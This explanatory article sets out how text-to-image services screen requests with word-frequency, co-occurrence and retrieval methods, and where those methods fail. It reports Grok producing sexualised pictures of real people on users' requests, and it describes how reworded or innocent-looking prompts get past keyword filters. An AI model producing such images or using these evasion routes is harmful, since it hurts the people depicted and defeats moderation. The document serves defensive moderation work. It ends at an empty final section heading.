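# Screening text-to-image requests by their keywords: what it catches and what it misses

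## How a text-to-image request is screened

A text-to-image service takes a written prompt, such as "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting", and uses a model to generate one or more images within seconds. Many services can also alter an uploaded photograph as the prompt directs. The request consists of the prompt and any uploaded picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products.

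Some requests seek harmful pictures: sexual images of real people made without their consent, sexual images of children, gore, hateful imagery, pictures that encourage self-harm, and deceptive images of politicians or public events. Each company defines the limits differently. The tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, also cover extremism, abuse and help with wrongdoing.

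*DIFFUSIONDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2023) collected 14 million images and their prompts from the public chat server where early users tried Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. More than 65,000 of the images came from prompts naming Donald Trump and more than 48,000 from prompts naming Joe Biden. These counts include innocent caricatures, so a politician's name alone doesn't show that a request is harmful. But some prompts asked for a politician "arrested in handcuffs", and others put female celebrities in sexual situations. The researchers found much of this material by looking at the words in the prompts, and a service that keeps a request log, a stored record of what users ask for, can do the same.

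### From prompt to picture

Wang and colleagues give the example prompt "baby yoda in a loading screen for grand theft auto 5", followed by "highly detailed", "digital art" and "concept art". Stable Diffusion first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps the first 75 tokens and drops the rest, so any text after that has no effect on the picture, although a word filter might still react to it.

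A text encoder then converts the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Embeddings are arranged so that similar items lie close together. For example, the embedding of "a happy dog" should lie nearer to that of "a cheerful puppy" than "a tax form". Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of texts and images to place a description near the picture it describes.

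*PromptMagician* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step, while the embedding of the prompt steers each step towards the description. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image to save computing power, then expands the result to full size. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the text. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce quite different pictures. Anyone who judges only the prompt is therefore judging a range of possible pictures, before knowing which one the user will get.

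Some newer systems combine the encoder and the image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the company's general language model, which also takes pictures as input. The text may then be only part of the request. For example, an instruction to change someone's clothes is hard to judge without knowing who is in the attached photograph.

### Where a service can step in

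A service can intervene at the prompt, in the model, or at the finished image.

The crudest check on a prompt is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that cause the service to refuse the request or hold it for a person to review. A prompt classifier scores the whole text for harm. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, notes that some filters score the prompt's embedding instead of its words.

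Both kinds of check use little computing power because they run before the service starts making a picture. OpenAI uses two such checks. A language model first compares the request with company policy and can refuse it. If the request reaches the image system, a second model examines the text and any uploaded picture together and can still stop the job.

To make the model itself safer, developers can filter explicit material out of its training data, edit the trained model so that it no longer produces a given concept (concept erasure), or steer the noise-removal steps away from unsafe content. None of these methods is fully reliable. *SHIFT* (2026), another paper on controlling image models, notes that data filtering does not fully prevent harmful pictures and that one well-known erasure method can have trouble removing concrete objects. Erasure has the advantage of remaining in the model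 when it is shared. *OPSD-Erase* points out that once a developer has published a model's code and weights (the numbers set by training), anyone can remove the filters around it. Keyword screening is therefore a tool for hosted services, where the operator controls what happens between the user and the model.

In the last step, an image classifier scores the finished picture for harm before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blurred images it scored as explicit, but Wang and colleagues found explicit images that had got past both the filter and the server's moderators. An image check runs only after the system has done the computation needed to generate the picture, but it checks the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

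OpenAI has published results for its layers working together, using prompts it wrote to draw forbidden images out of the larger ChatGPT Images 2.5 model. Of these attempts, 77.0% produced an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have resulted in a forbidden picture reaching the user. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones, most of which produced an acceptable picture. OpenAI combines the blocks from all layers, so the contribution of the prompt checks is unknown. Since a prompt written to cause harm may still produce an acceptable picture, a filter's score depends on whether the tester counts harmful prompts or harmful pictures.

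### How to measure a filter

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. Its filter flags 200, including 40 of the harmful ones. Four measures describe the result.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all requests that are harmful | 50 of 10,000, or 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 40 of 200, or 20% |
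| Recall | Share of harmful requests that the filter flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the filter flags | 160 of 9,950, or 1.6% |

Four out of five flags in the example are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 1.6%, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If only 5 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the filter performed as before, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 160 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 2%. At OpenAI's volume, a check that wrongly stopped one in a thousand harmless pictures would stop more than half a million of them a day.

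The base rate can also distort a test of a filter. Wang and colleagues checked an off-the-shelf prompt classifier by labelling 2,000 prompts by hand. Because the classifier flagged few prompts in the full collection, they drew a sample in which half the prompts were flagged. Precision was 0.36, meaning that nearly two flags in three were wrong. Recall was 0.96 in the sample, but unflagged prompts were far more common in the full collection, so each harmful prompt the classifier had missed represented many others. Correcting for this cut recall to 0.67. The same correction cut recall for an image classifier they tested from 0.97 to 0.30. Both classifiers are several years old, so these results are a poor guide to what a good one can do today, but anyone who tests a filter on a balanced sample faces the same problem.

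In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), in early tests with partner companies the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Precision therefore roughly doubled with no loss of recall, and people had about half as many images to review. However, a single recall figure can hide differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that recall was about 61% for abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. They argue that services need such numbers to decide how high a score should trigger a flag and when a human should take over. Lowering the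 score needed for a flag usually catches more harmful images but also produces more false alarms.

### What people type

Word statistics suit prompts because many prompts read more like lists than sentences, with a subject followed by words about style. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined three public collections of prompts, including Wang and colleagues' DiffusionDB. They sorted the vocabulary into words for the picture's subject, its form, and the intent behind it. Of the 50 most frequent terms, 25 concerned form ("detailed", "painting", "cinematic") and nine the subject ("portrait", "face"). Only three, including "beautiful", seemed to express intent.

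Prompts are also long. The median was 20 terms in the log from Midjourney, a commercial image service, and 26 in DiffusionDB, compared with about two for a web search. A moderator has much more text to work with than a search engine, but most of it is decoration that appears in harmless and harmful prompts alike, and counting common words mainly turns up this decoration. Pairs of words are a better guide to the subject. In DiffusionDB, the three most strongly linked pairs were the first names and surnames of Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Joe Biden.

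Users also repeat prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied about six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. They found that 40% to 50% of submissions were exact repeats, and their monthly counts imply that the share rose from 40% in October 2023 to 55% in April 2024. Wording also became more formulaic over those months, as users picked up popular tags from one another.

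Much of the exact repetition seems to come from individuals resubmitting a prompt to get another result. The most frequent prompt in DiffusionDB appeared 1,010 times, always from the same user, and Xie and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the dataset's distinct prompts came from more than one user. Different users mostly share phrases rather than whole prompts, so a rule against a phrase could affect many users at once, while a rule against one exact prompt would stop a persistent user from resubmitting it. Users also reword their prompts often, and the typical user changed three to five terms between one prompt and the next in a session.

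These collections are an imperfect guide to current services. The prompts came largely from enthusiasts and were overwhelmingly in English. Wang and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion users commonly separated keywords with commas, but users of Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did so less often. The newest log ends in April 2024, almost a year before OpenAI built image generation into its language model. People who instruct such a system in ordinary sentences may use fewer stock phrases.

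### The proposal to use keywords for moderation

*PromptMagician* suggests that a tool for exploring prompt keywords could help moderators. Feng and colleagues built PromptMagician for ordinary people who wanted better pictures but did not know what to type. It looks up similar past prompts in DiffusionDB, picks out the keywords typical of each group of pictures, and shows words and pictures side by side.

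In one paragraph on other possible uses, the paper suggests that the recommended keywords, and the view that links keywords to images, could help content reviewers find harmful content "prompted by specific groups of words" and limit the use of such prompts. It is sensible to look at groups of words, since a celebrity's name and a word for undress may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

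Feng and colleagues did not test the idea. Their user study and expert interviews dealt with creative work, and they report no trial with moderators or harmful prompts. DiffusionDB would have been poor data for such a test anyway. They describe it as excluding harmful images, and although some slipped through, the log comes from a server that banned such material, so we cannot learn from it how people behave where they expect to get it.

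A badly chosen keyword also does more damage in moderation than in suggestions to an artist, who can ignore it. If a reviewer turns it into a rule, the service refuses everyone who types it, including people with harmless requests, while anyone who finds another word gets through. The proposal's value therefore depends on how many harmful requests word statistics catch in a live request log, which ones they miss, and how many legitimate requests the service refuses as a result.

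## Finding telltale words by frequency and co-occurrence

A word helps identify a group of prompts if it appears much more often in that group than in other prompts. To find such words, a program splits prompts into terms, counts the terms and compares the counts between groups. It can do the same with pairs of words, which matters in moderation because two words that are harmless alone may make a harmful request together. These calculations don't measure harm, so a person or another model has to judge which prompts are harmful before a moderator can make much use of the counts.

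### Turning prompts into terms

In PromptMagician, a keyword can be a single word or a short phrase. To find phrases, the program counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The prompt "castle at night, unreal engine" contains five words and four two-word runs: "castle at", "at night", "night unreal" and "unreal engine". Most runs are words that happen to be next to each other and seldom recur, but "unreal engine", the name of a program for rendering video games, appears in many prompts.

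Feng and colleagues then drop stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and"). They keep stop words that are inside longer phrases, so "trending on Artstation" stays whole. Artstation is a website where artists show their work.

Stop lists can remove words that matter in moderation. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared the language of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. They warn that a stop list would delete "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate on abortion. In a request log, a list containing "her" and "off" would turn "take her jacket off" into "take jacket". They also argue that the real problem is the scoring, which puts words like "the" at the top of many rankings because they are frequent, and that a better score would rank them lower without a stop list.

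Other cleaning steps can also remove evidence. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic stripped emojis and special characters from their CivitAI prompts and left out the 3% that were not in English. They also reduced words to their dictionary forms, so "dress" and "dresses" count as one term. These choices are reasonable in a study of style, but a moderator who copied them would miss requests that are in Turkish or rely on an emoji.

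Simple totals of how often each term appears are of little use for finding telltale words. The most frequent term that Xie and colleagues found in DiffusionDB was the comma, followed by "of", "a" and "by". The first descriptive word on their list, "detailed", appeared in about 30% of all prompts.

Repetition distorts the totals too. Removing exact duplicates helps, but a user who changes one word each time is still counted every time. This also happens with harmful requests. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) confirmed 1,526 cases in which users obtained sexualised pictures of real people from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Nine users accounted for a fifth of these cases. A service can tell one person's habit from a widespread one by counting how many different users typed a term, as well as how many prompts contain it.

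### Scoring words within a group of similar prompts

PromptMagician retrieves past prompts whose pictures match the user's request and sorts them into clusters of similar images. It then gives each keyword in each cluster a TF-IDF score, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The score is the product of two numbers:

tf = uses of the keyword in the cluster ÷ uses of all keywords in the cluster

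idf = lg (prompts retrieved ÷ retrieved prompts containing the keyword)

Here lg is the logarithm to base 10, so lg 100 is 2. The tf part is higher the more common a keyword is in the cluster. The idf part is large for a keyword that few of the retrieved prompts contain, and is zero for one that they all contain.

In an invented example, the program retrieves 200 prompts, and one cluster holds 100 keyword uses. The word "bioluminescent" accounts for 8 of those uses and appears in 10 of the 200 prompts. Its tf is 0.08, its idf is lg 20, or 1.301, and its score is 0.104. "Highly detailed" is more common in the cluster, with 10 uses, but it appears in 160 of the 200 prompts. Its idf is therefore only 0.097, and its score is 0.0097, less than a tenth of the score for the more distinctive "bioluminescent".

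The program then puts the scores within each cluster on a common scale and assigns each keyword to the cluster where it scores highest. "Unreal", "engine" and "unreal engine" usually end up in the same cluster with similar scores, because people seldom type one word without the other. The program keeps the phrase and deletes the two single words.

Merging leaves some ambiguity. Because people use "nude" in many ways, the word would probably score differently from "nude lipstick" and stay on the list as a separate keyword, with a count that still includes its uses in "nude lipstick". Some filler also stays on the list. One participant in Feng and colleagues' user study noticed that some recommended keywords, such as "highly detailed", were general-purpose and not tied to a particular subject.

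### Why a shared harmful word can score low

The idf formula creates a more serious problem for moderation, because it uses only the retrieved prompts. Suppose a reviewer looks up a prompt that asks for an actress undressed, and the search works well, returning 200 prompts, 180 of which contain "undress". The idf of "undress" is then lg (200 ÷ 180), or 0.046. If the word makes up 8 of the 100 keyword uses in a cluster, it scores about 0.004, less than half the score of "highly detailed" in the earlier example. If all 200 prompts contained it, it would score zero.

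This does no harm to an artist, because someone who has typed "cat" gains nothing from a suggestion to add "cat" and wants to know how one group of cat pictures differs from another. But a reviewer often needs the word that the prompts have in common, and the better the search is at finding similar harmful prompts, the lower that word ranks.

TF-IDF also fails if a reviewer tries to avoid this by treating all the harmful prompts as one long document and all the harmless ones as another, for a reason that Monroe and colleagues explain. The usual idf depends on how many documents contain a word. With only two documents, any word that appears in both gets an idf of zero, however much more often it appears in one. When they compared the two parties' speeches on abortion this way, the top words were those that only one party had used, such as "bankruptcy". In a request log, a single innocent use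 of "undress" would reduce the word's score to zero.

### Comparing with a background log

The remedy is to compare the retrieved prompts with a much larger background set, such as the whole request log. Elastic's *Significant terms aggregation* describes a feature of the search engine Elasticsearch that does this kind of comparison. The feature compares how often a term appears in a "foreground" set, usually the results of a search, with how often it appears in a background set, usually the whole collection.

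Elastic's example uses about five million crime records from different police forces. Bicycle theft makes up 1.3% of all crimes but 7.7% of those handled by the British Transport Police, which covers railways and stations. One of Elastic's scores multiplies the absolute change in a term's share by the relative change. Bicycle theft's share is 6.4 percentage points higher in the Transport Police's records, or 5.8 times as large, so its score is 0.064 × 5.8, or about 0.37. Elastic combines the two changes because the absolute change alone favours common terms and the relative change alone favours rare ones.

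In the moderation example, suppose 1% of all prompts in the log contain "undress". The word appears in 90% of the retrieved prompts, so it is 90 times as common there as in the whole log and goes to the top of the list. A phrase such as "highly detailed" would stand out only if people used it more in these prompts than in the rest of the log.

The choice of background determines which words stand out. Elastic notes that a search for "Madrid" in a worldwide collection may turn up "Spanish" as a significant term. If the background contains only documents that mention Spain, "Spanish" is too common to stand out, and words such as "capital" do instead. A moderator who wants the words that separate abuse from fan art can therefore compare harmful prompts about actresses with other prompts that name actresses. Comparing them with the whole log would probably yield the actresses' names, which are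 less useful in a rule.

A service can also compare this week's requests with those of earlier months. This can quickly show that a new phrase is spreading, because nobody has to judge whether the requests are harmful. But the phrase may just as well come from a new film as from a new form of abuse.

### Allowing for chance

Dividing a word's frequency in harmful prompts by its frequency in harmless ones gives rare words too much weight. If a misspelling appears once in the harmful prompts and never in the harmless ones, the ratio is infinite. Monroe and colleagues found a similar problem in Senate speeches on abortion. The odds that a Republican would use a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those for a Democrat, which makes sense, but for "April" the figure was 7.4. Subtracting one party's percentage from the other's gave common words too much weight instead, with "to" as the most Democratic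 word and "the" among the most Republican.

Their solution is a log-odds score with a prior. The odds of a word are its number of uses divided by the uses of all other words, and the score compares the logarithm of the odds in two groups of texts. The prior is an imaginary sample of ordinary text, added to both groups before the comparison. It pulls every word towards its usual frequency, so a word needs a good deal of real evidence to stand out. For harmful and harmless prompts, the formula is:

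log-odds = ln [(h + a) ÷ (H + A − h − a)] − ln [(b + a) ÷ (B + A − b − a)]

Here *h* is the number of times the word appears in harmful prompts and *H* is the total number of words in them; *b* and *B* are the same for harmless prompts. *A* is the size of the imaginary sample, and *a* is the number of times the word would appear in it at its usual rate. Dividing by the approximate standard error gives a z-score, which shows how large the difference is compared with what chance could produce:

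z = log-odds ÷ √[1 ÷ (h + a) + 1 ÷ (b + a)]

The table applies this to an invented log containing 10,000 words of harmful prompts and 1,000,000 words of harmless ones, using an imaginary sample of 1,000 words. The usual rates come from the two groups combined.

| Term | Uses in harmful prompts | Uses in harmless prompts | Log-odds | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "undress" | 60 | 600 | 2.22 | 16.5 |
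| a one-off misspelling | 1 | 0 | 11.43 | 0.36 |
| "detailed" | 200 | 21,000 | −0.05 | −0.67 |

The misspelling has by far the largest log-odds, but its z-score is close to zero because it appears only once. "Undress" has a large z-score even though most of its uses are harmless, because it is ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones.

In the Senate speeches, Monroe and colleagues based the prior on the senators' speeches about all subjects. This removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the list of the 20 most Republican words on abortion and brought in words such as "infant", "brutal" and "alive". The method still ranks words without giving a natural cutoff. For a short list, the researchers offer a stricter version that sets most words' scores to exactly zero but takes much more computation. They tried it on speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties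 have no reason to differ, and only a few words got a nonzero score. A moderation team could run a similar check by randomly splitting its harmless prompts into two halves and comparing them. If the method finds many telltale words, it is picking up noise.

### Scoring pairs of words

A single word is often too broad for a rule. To find words that belong together, a program can use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

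PMI = log₂ [P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))]

P(A) is the share of prompts containing word A, and P(A and B) is the share containing both A and B. The ratio inside the brackets is called lift. A lift of 1 gives a PMI of 0, and each doubling of the lift adds 1 to the PMI.

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a version of this measure to help dictionary makers, among others. In 44 million words of news reports, "set" came shortly before "in" 795 times and shortly before "off" only 463 times. The measure still identified the phrasal verb "set off", with a PMI of 6.2 compared with 1.8 for "set" and "in", because "in" is so common that it appears near almost every word.

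Church and Hanks counted a pair only if the second word followed within a few words of the first. For prompts that read like lists, counting two words anywhere in the same prompt makes more sense, since a name at the beginning and a word for undress at the end describe the same picture. This also counts some accidental pairs, such as an actress's name and the "nude" in "nude lipstick".

Fixed phrases should be merged into single terms before this step, or they will fill the top of the list. This happened when Xie and colleagues ranked word pairs in DiffusionDB, though they used a different measure of association. Their strongest pairs included the names of politicians and actors, as well as "blade" with "runner" and "contest" with "winner". Once "emma watson" is a single term, the program can look for the words that accompany it unusually often.

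In an invented log of 100,000 prompts, word A appears in 2,000 and word B in 1,000. If the words occurred independently, we would expect them to appear together in 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 20 prompts. They appear together in 400, so the lift is 20 and the PMI is 4.32. That is well above 3, the level at which Church and Hanks found that pairs tended to become interesting.

So far we know only that A and B go together. They could be "wedding" and "dress". Now suppose reviewers read all the prompts containing A and mark the harmful ones:

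| Prompts containing | Number | Harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with or without B | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |
| A and B | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| A without B | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% |

A rule against A would stop 1,660 harmless prompts to catch 340 harmful ones. A rule against the pair would stop only 100 harmless prompts and still catch 300 of the 340. These counts come entirely from the reviewers' labels, which don't affect the PMI. If the reviewers had labeled only 4 of the 400 prompts containing the pair as harmful, instead of 300, the PMI would still be 4.32, but a rule against the pair would be useless.

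### Why the scores need harm labels

Even when a program starts from harmful prompts, it also picks up harmless words that appear alongside the harmful ones. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) presents a method for finding the words that make a prompt harmful. When the method picked one word per prompt, the most frequent picks were plainly harmful, but when it picked two, they also included words such as "legs" and "woman", which often accompany the harmful ones. The same would happen with log-odds or PMI. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 81% of the people Grok's users targeted appeared to be women, so "woman" and "her" could well score highly in a log of such requests. A rule against those words would block requests for ordinary pictures of women.

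Labels for whether a prompt is harmful should come from a source that does not depend on the words being scored. If a prompt classifier supplies them, the high-scoring words will partly be the ones that the classifier already responds to. Reviewers can judge the whole request, and an image classifier evaluates the picture, so either can mark a prompt as harmful when its wording looks innocent.

Labelling takes a lot of work, and the labels contain errors. Fontana and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an openly available model that reads text and images, on about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made a picture. The model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 58%. Word counts based on the model's flags alone would have drawn about two-fifths of their "harmful" material from conversations the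 annotator rejected.

People also disagree about how to label conversations. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200, their agreement was substantial but imperfect, at about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. They differed, for example, over whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. Only one annotator checked the 2,643 flagged conversations, because the researchers wanted to limit how many people saw disturbing material.

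It also matters which prompts get a label. If reviewers see only what an existing filter has flagged, the statistics cannot show which kinds of request the filter misses. Labelling a random sample avoids this but takes a lot of work. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, reviewers have to read 1,000 prompts to find about five harmful ones.

Elastic describes a technique for finding wrongly filed films. The user finds the words typical of descriptions of films marked as adult, then searches for those words among films without the mark. A moderation team could similarly take the telltale words from confirmed harmful prompts, search the unflagged part of the log for them, and have reviewers label the results. Requiring several of the words at once returns a short list with a high share of harmful prompts, while accepting any one of them finds more harmful prompts but also many more harmless ones.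 Either way, the search finds only requests that share some vocabulary with known harmful ones.

### Rare pairs and too many pairs

PMI exaggerates the importance of rare pairs. If two misspelled words each appear only once in the log of 100,000 prompts, and both are in the same prompt, they appear together once, compared with the 0.00001 times expected by chance. The lift is therefore 100,000 and the PMI is 16.6, while the pair that appeared together 400 times has a PMI of only 4.32.

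*Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* discusses a correction called PMI², which adds the logarithm of the pair's frequency to its PMI and so favours frequent pairs. In this example, the one-off pair's score falls to 0 and the frequent pair's falls to −3.6, so the gap narrows but the one-off pair still ranks higher. Any two words that appear only together get the maximum score of 0, whether they appear once or a thousand times.

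A minimum count is a cruder solution that works here. Church and Hanks ignored pairs seen five times or fewer. Elastic's feature requires a term to appear in at least three documents by default, because terms that appear once are often typing errors. Estimating precision from labelled prompts also requires a minimum. If 3 of 4 prompts containing a pair are harmful, the precision is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. With 300 out of 400, the range is roughly 70% to 79%. But a high minimum hides new or unusual combinations until many people have used them.

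The number of possible pairs is also a problem. Xie and colleagues counted 182,386 distinct terms in DiffusionDB, which can form 16.6 billion pairs and about a thousand trillion groups of three. A prompt of 30 different terms, about the average length, contains 435 pairs. Most of the possible pairs never occur, and some of those that do will look statistically significant by chance. If a service tested 10 million unrelated pairs and accepted a 5% risk of a false positive on each, it would get about 500,000 false positives.

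A service can reduce the number of pairs it has to check by taking one term in each pair from a fixed list. With a list of 1,000 names and 10,000 common terms, it has 10 million pairs to check instead of billions, and it can use a stricter statistical test to account for checking that many. But the list cannot include every private person whose photograph someone might upload.

Fontana and colleagues reduced the number of possible pairs much further by counting kinds of request instead of words. A language model summarised each of the 1,526 confirmed conversations, and another tool grouped the summaries into 11 kinds of request, such as removing clothes, changing the pose or making fabric transparent. This left only 55 possible pairs. The researchers calculated each pair's lift and kept the pairs that passed a significance test corrected for the number of tests. Most of the requests about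 clothing and exposure formed one connected group, while changes of pose were separate. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of request.

Grouping requests by meaning brings together those that share no telltale word. Opening two buttons on a shirt and splitting a dress into two pieces both expose more of the body, but a word count would treat the two requests as unrelated. Fontana and colleagues argue that moderation based narrowly on explicit sexual keywords would miss much of what they found.

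Their lift scores are limited in a similar way to PromptMagician's idf, because they come only from harmful conversations. The most common kind of request, making clothes more revealing, appeared in 60% of the conversations. No pair that includes it can have a lift above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, even if the two requests always occur together. The scores show how people combine requests when they produce harmful pictures. A service would also have to count the same 11 kinds of request in harmless conversations to learn which combinations distinguish harmful requests from ordinary edits, such as trying on a costume or changing a pose.

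## Looking up similar past prompts

Retrieval can connect requests that mean much the same but share no keyword, such as "a soldier lying in a pool of blood" and "dead infantryman, gory wound". The service converts its stored prompts or pictures and each new prompt into embeddings, then returns the stored items closest to the new prompt. A reviewer or another model can then compare the new request with earlier ones.

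### How PromptMagician searches

Feng and colleagues use CLIP for the search. Because it places texts and images in the same space, a program can measure the distance between a sentence and a picture directly. PromptMagician uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To find a · b, the program multiplies each number in one embedding by the matching number in the other and adds the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two embeddings. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24 ÷ 25, or 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 0 and the distance is 1. PromptMagician's embeddings have 512 numbers instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

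The program compares the new prompt with stored pictures rather than stored prompts. Feng and colleagues chose this because identical or very similar prompts in DiffusionDB often produced very different pictures, which a search of the prompts could not distinguish.

Even a text and a picture that match well are not very close in cosine distance. Wang and colleagues compared the prompts in DiffusionDB with the pictures generated from them and found an average distance of 0.71, with most pairs within a few hundredths of that. The search therefore relies on how the pictures rank, and a cutoff that works between two texts would not work between a text and a picture.

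To group the retrieved pictures, the program joins the 512 numbers that represent each picture to the 512 that represent its prompt. Feng and colleagues found that using both sets of numbers was better than using either alone at bringing together similar pictures that had similar prompts. The right number of groups isn't known in advance, so the program uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each picture as its own group and keeps merging neighbouring groups until a single tree contains them all.

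Very large groups in the tree are full of generic words that hide the specific ones, so the program limits how many smaller groups or pictures can sit under a branch to between 3 and 20, depending on how many pictures it retrieved. It also drops groups whose parts lie far apart, then uses TF-IDF scores to pick out keywords for each remaining group. These limits suit an artist browsing for styles, but they would need to change for a moderator who wants to see hundreds of near-identical requests as one large group.

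### What a reviewer gains

A reviewer who finds one harmful prompt can use it to look for others with a similar meaning. The search can also start from a picture. Wang and colleagues mention Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion images that accepts either a description or an example image. With a tool like this, a reviewer could search from a picture confirmed as harmful and read the prompts behind similar pictures. This would bring up innocent-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures. The joined embedding is less suited to this because half of it comes from the innocent wording, which pulls the item away from other harmful ones.

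Searching by picture cannot find requests that a service refused before generating anything, because there is no picture to store. To learn from those refusals, the service has to compare new prompts with past ones.

CLIP also handles some prompts badly. Wang and colleagues looked at pairs in which the picture was unusually far from its prompt. In about 1,100 distinct pairs, the user had kept the settings close to their defaults, and most of these prompts were very short, not in English or made up mainly of emojis. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the picture itself may not have matched the prompt. Either way, searching with such a prompt is likely to return poor matches.

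A similarity search can also return items that resemble the original in ways that don't matter to a moderator. CLIP's embeddings reflect a picture's style as well as its subject, so the neighbours of a gory battle scene may include harmless battle paintings, and the reviewer still has to judge each result.

### What the stored collection contains

A search always returns the closest matches in the collection, even if they are not very similar to the new prompt. If the collection has no harmful examples close to that prompt, the nearest results will be harmless, and the request may look safer than it is.

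DiffusionDB contains some harmful images that got past the server's ban, although Feng and colleagues describe it as free of them. Wang and colleagues kept these images in the dataset, scored every prompt and picture for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe, and left researchers to choose their own cutoff. They also set up a form for reporting harmful items and promised to remove them.

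The collection also includes pictures that Stable Diffusion's own filter blurred, which Wang and colleagues marked with a special score. The prompts behind these pictures could be useful to a moderator, but a search by picture would probably miss them because the strong blur leaves little of the original content for CLIP to recognise.

DiffusionDB contains some harmful prompts that are not sexual. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords and found one prompt asking for scientists putting microchips into a vaccine and another for invented scenes from the war in Ukraine. But they say their classifiers flagged only a small share of items, and all the material dates from August 2022. A moderator who used this collection would find few harmful prompts similar to a new request, and none written since then.

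Public collections of harmful prompts could fill part of the gap. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of them, with about 120,000 prompts in total. Around 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other kind of harm accounted for more than 7.72%. About a quarter did not explicitly ask for anything harmful. Only 1.6% were in a language other than English, including two prompts in Arabic and six in Russian. A library built from these collections would have many prompts similar to an English request for nudity, but few similar to a request for political disinformation and almost none similar to a request in Arabic.

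The labels are not reliable either. When Bavalatti and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts into a single set of categories, the results often differed from the datasets' own labels. For example, the model put most of the prompts labelled as discrimination under sexual content. A service that combined several collections would have to relabel the prompts under its own rules.

### Class-RAG, a library built for moderation

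*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system that researchers at Meta built and tested specifically for moderation. The system combines a library of labelled prompts with a language model that makes the decision. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant material and giving it to a language model along with the question.

The library started with 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts. Each entry has a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label. When a new prompt arrives, the system works as follows:

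1. An embedding model called DRAGON RoBERTa, designed for searching text, converts the prompt into an embedding.
2. A search program finds the two nearest safe prompts and the two nearest unsafe ones.
3. A language model reads the new prompt together with these four examples and their explanations.
4. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" becomes the prompt's score.

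Including both kinds of example lets the model compare the new prompt with similar cases of each. The model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. They also trained it to list the examples that influenced its answer and explain why, but in use it stops after the one-word answer to save time. A reviewer can therefore see which four examples the model received, but not which ones influenced its answer.

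The library came from CoPro, a collection of prompts built for another filter, Latent Guard. Chen and colleagues grouped CoPro's training prompts by concept, divided each concept's safe and unsafe prompts into seven clusters, and kept the most central prompt from each cluster. This reduced 61,128 prompts to 7,050 while keeping a range of examples.

Some of the entries are odd. A stored prompt in which a surgeon's "steady hand" guides a scalpel is labelled "unsafe", while another in which the surgeon's hand is "confident" is labelled "safe". The explanation given for the "unsafe" label is that surgery may trigger self-harm. A larger language model wrote these explanations after being told the label, so it produced a reason whether or not the label was sensible. A reviewer who saw only the explanations could easily mistake a labelling error for a deliberate policy. A third entry, about an old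 man telling stories of his youth, is labelled "unsafe" and has an error message in place of an explanation.

### How well it worked

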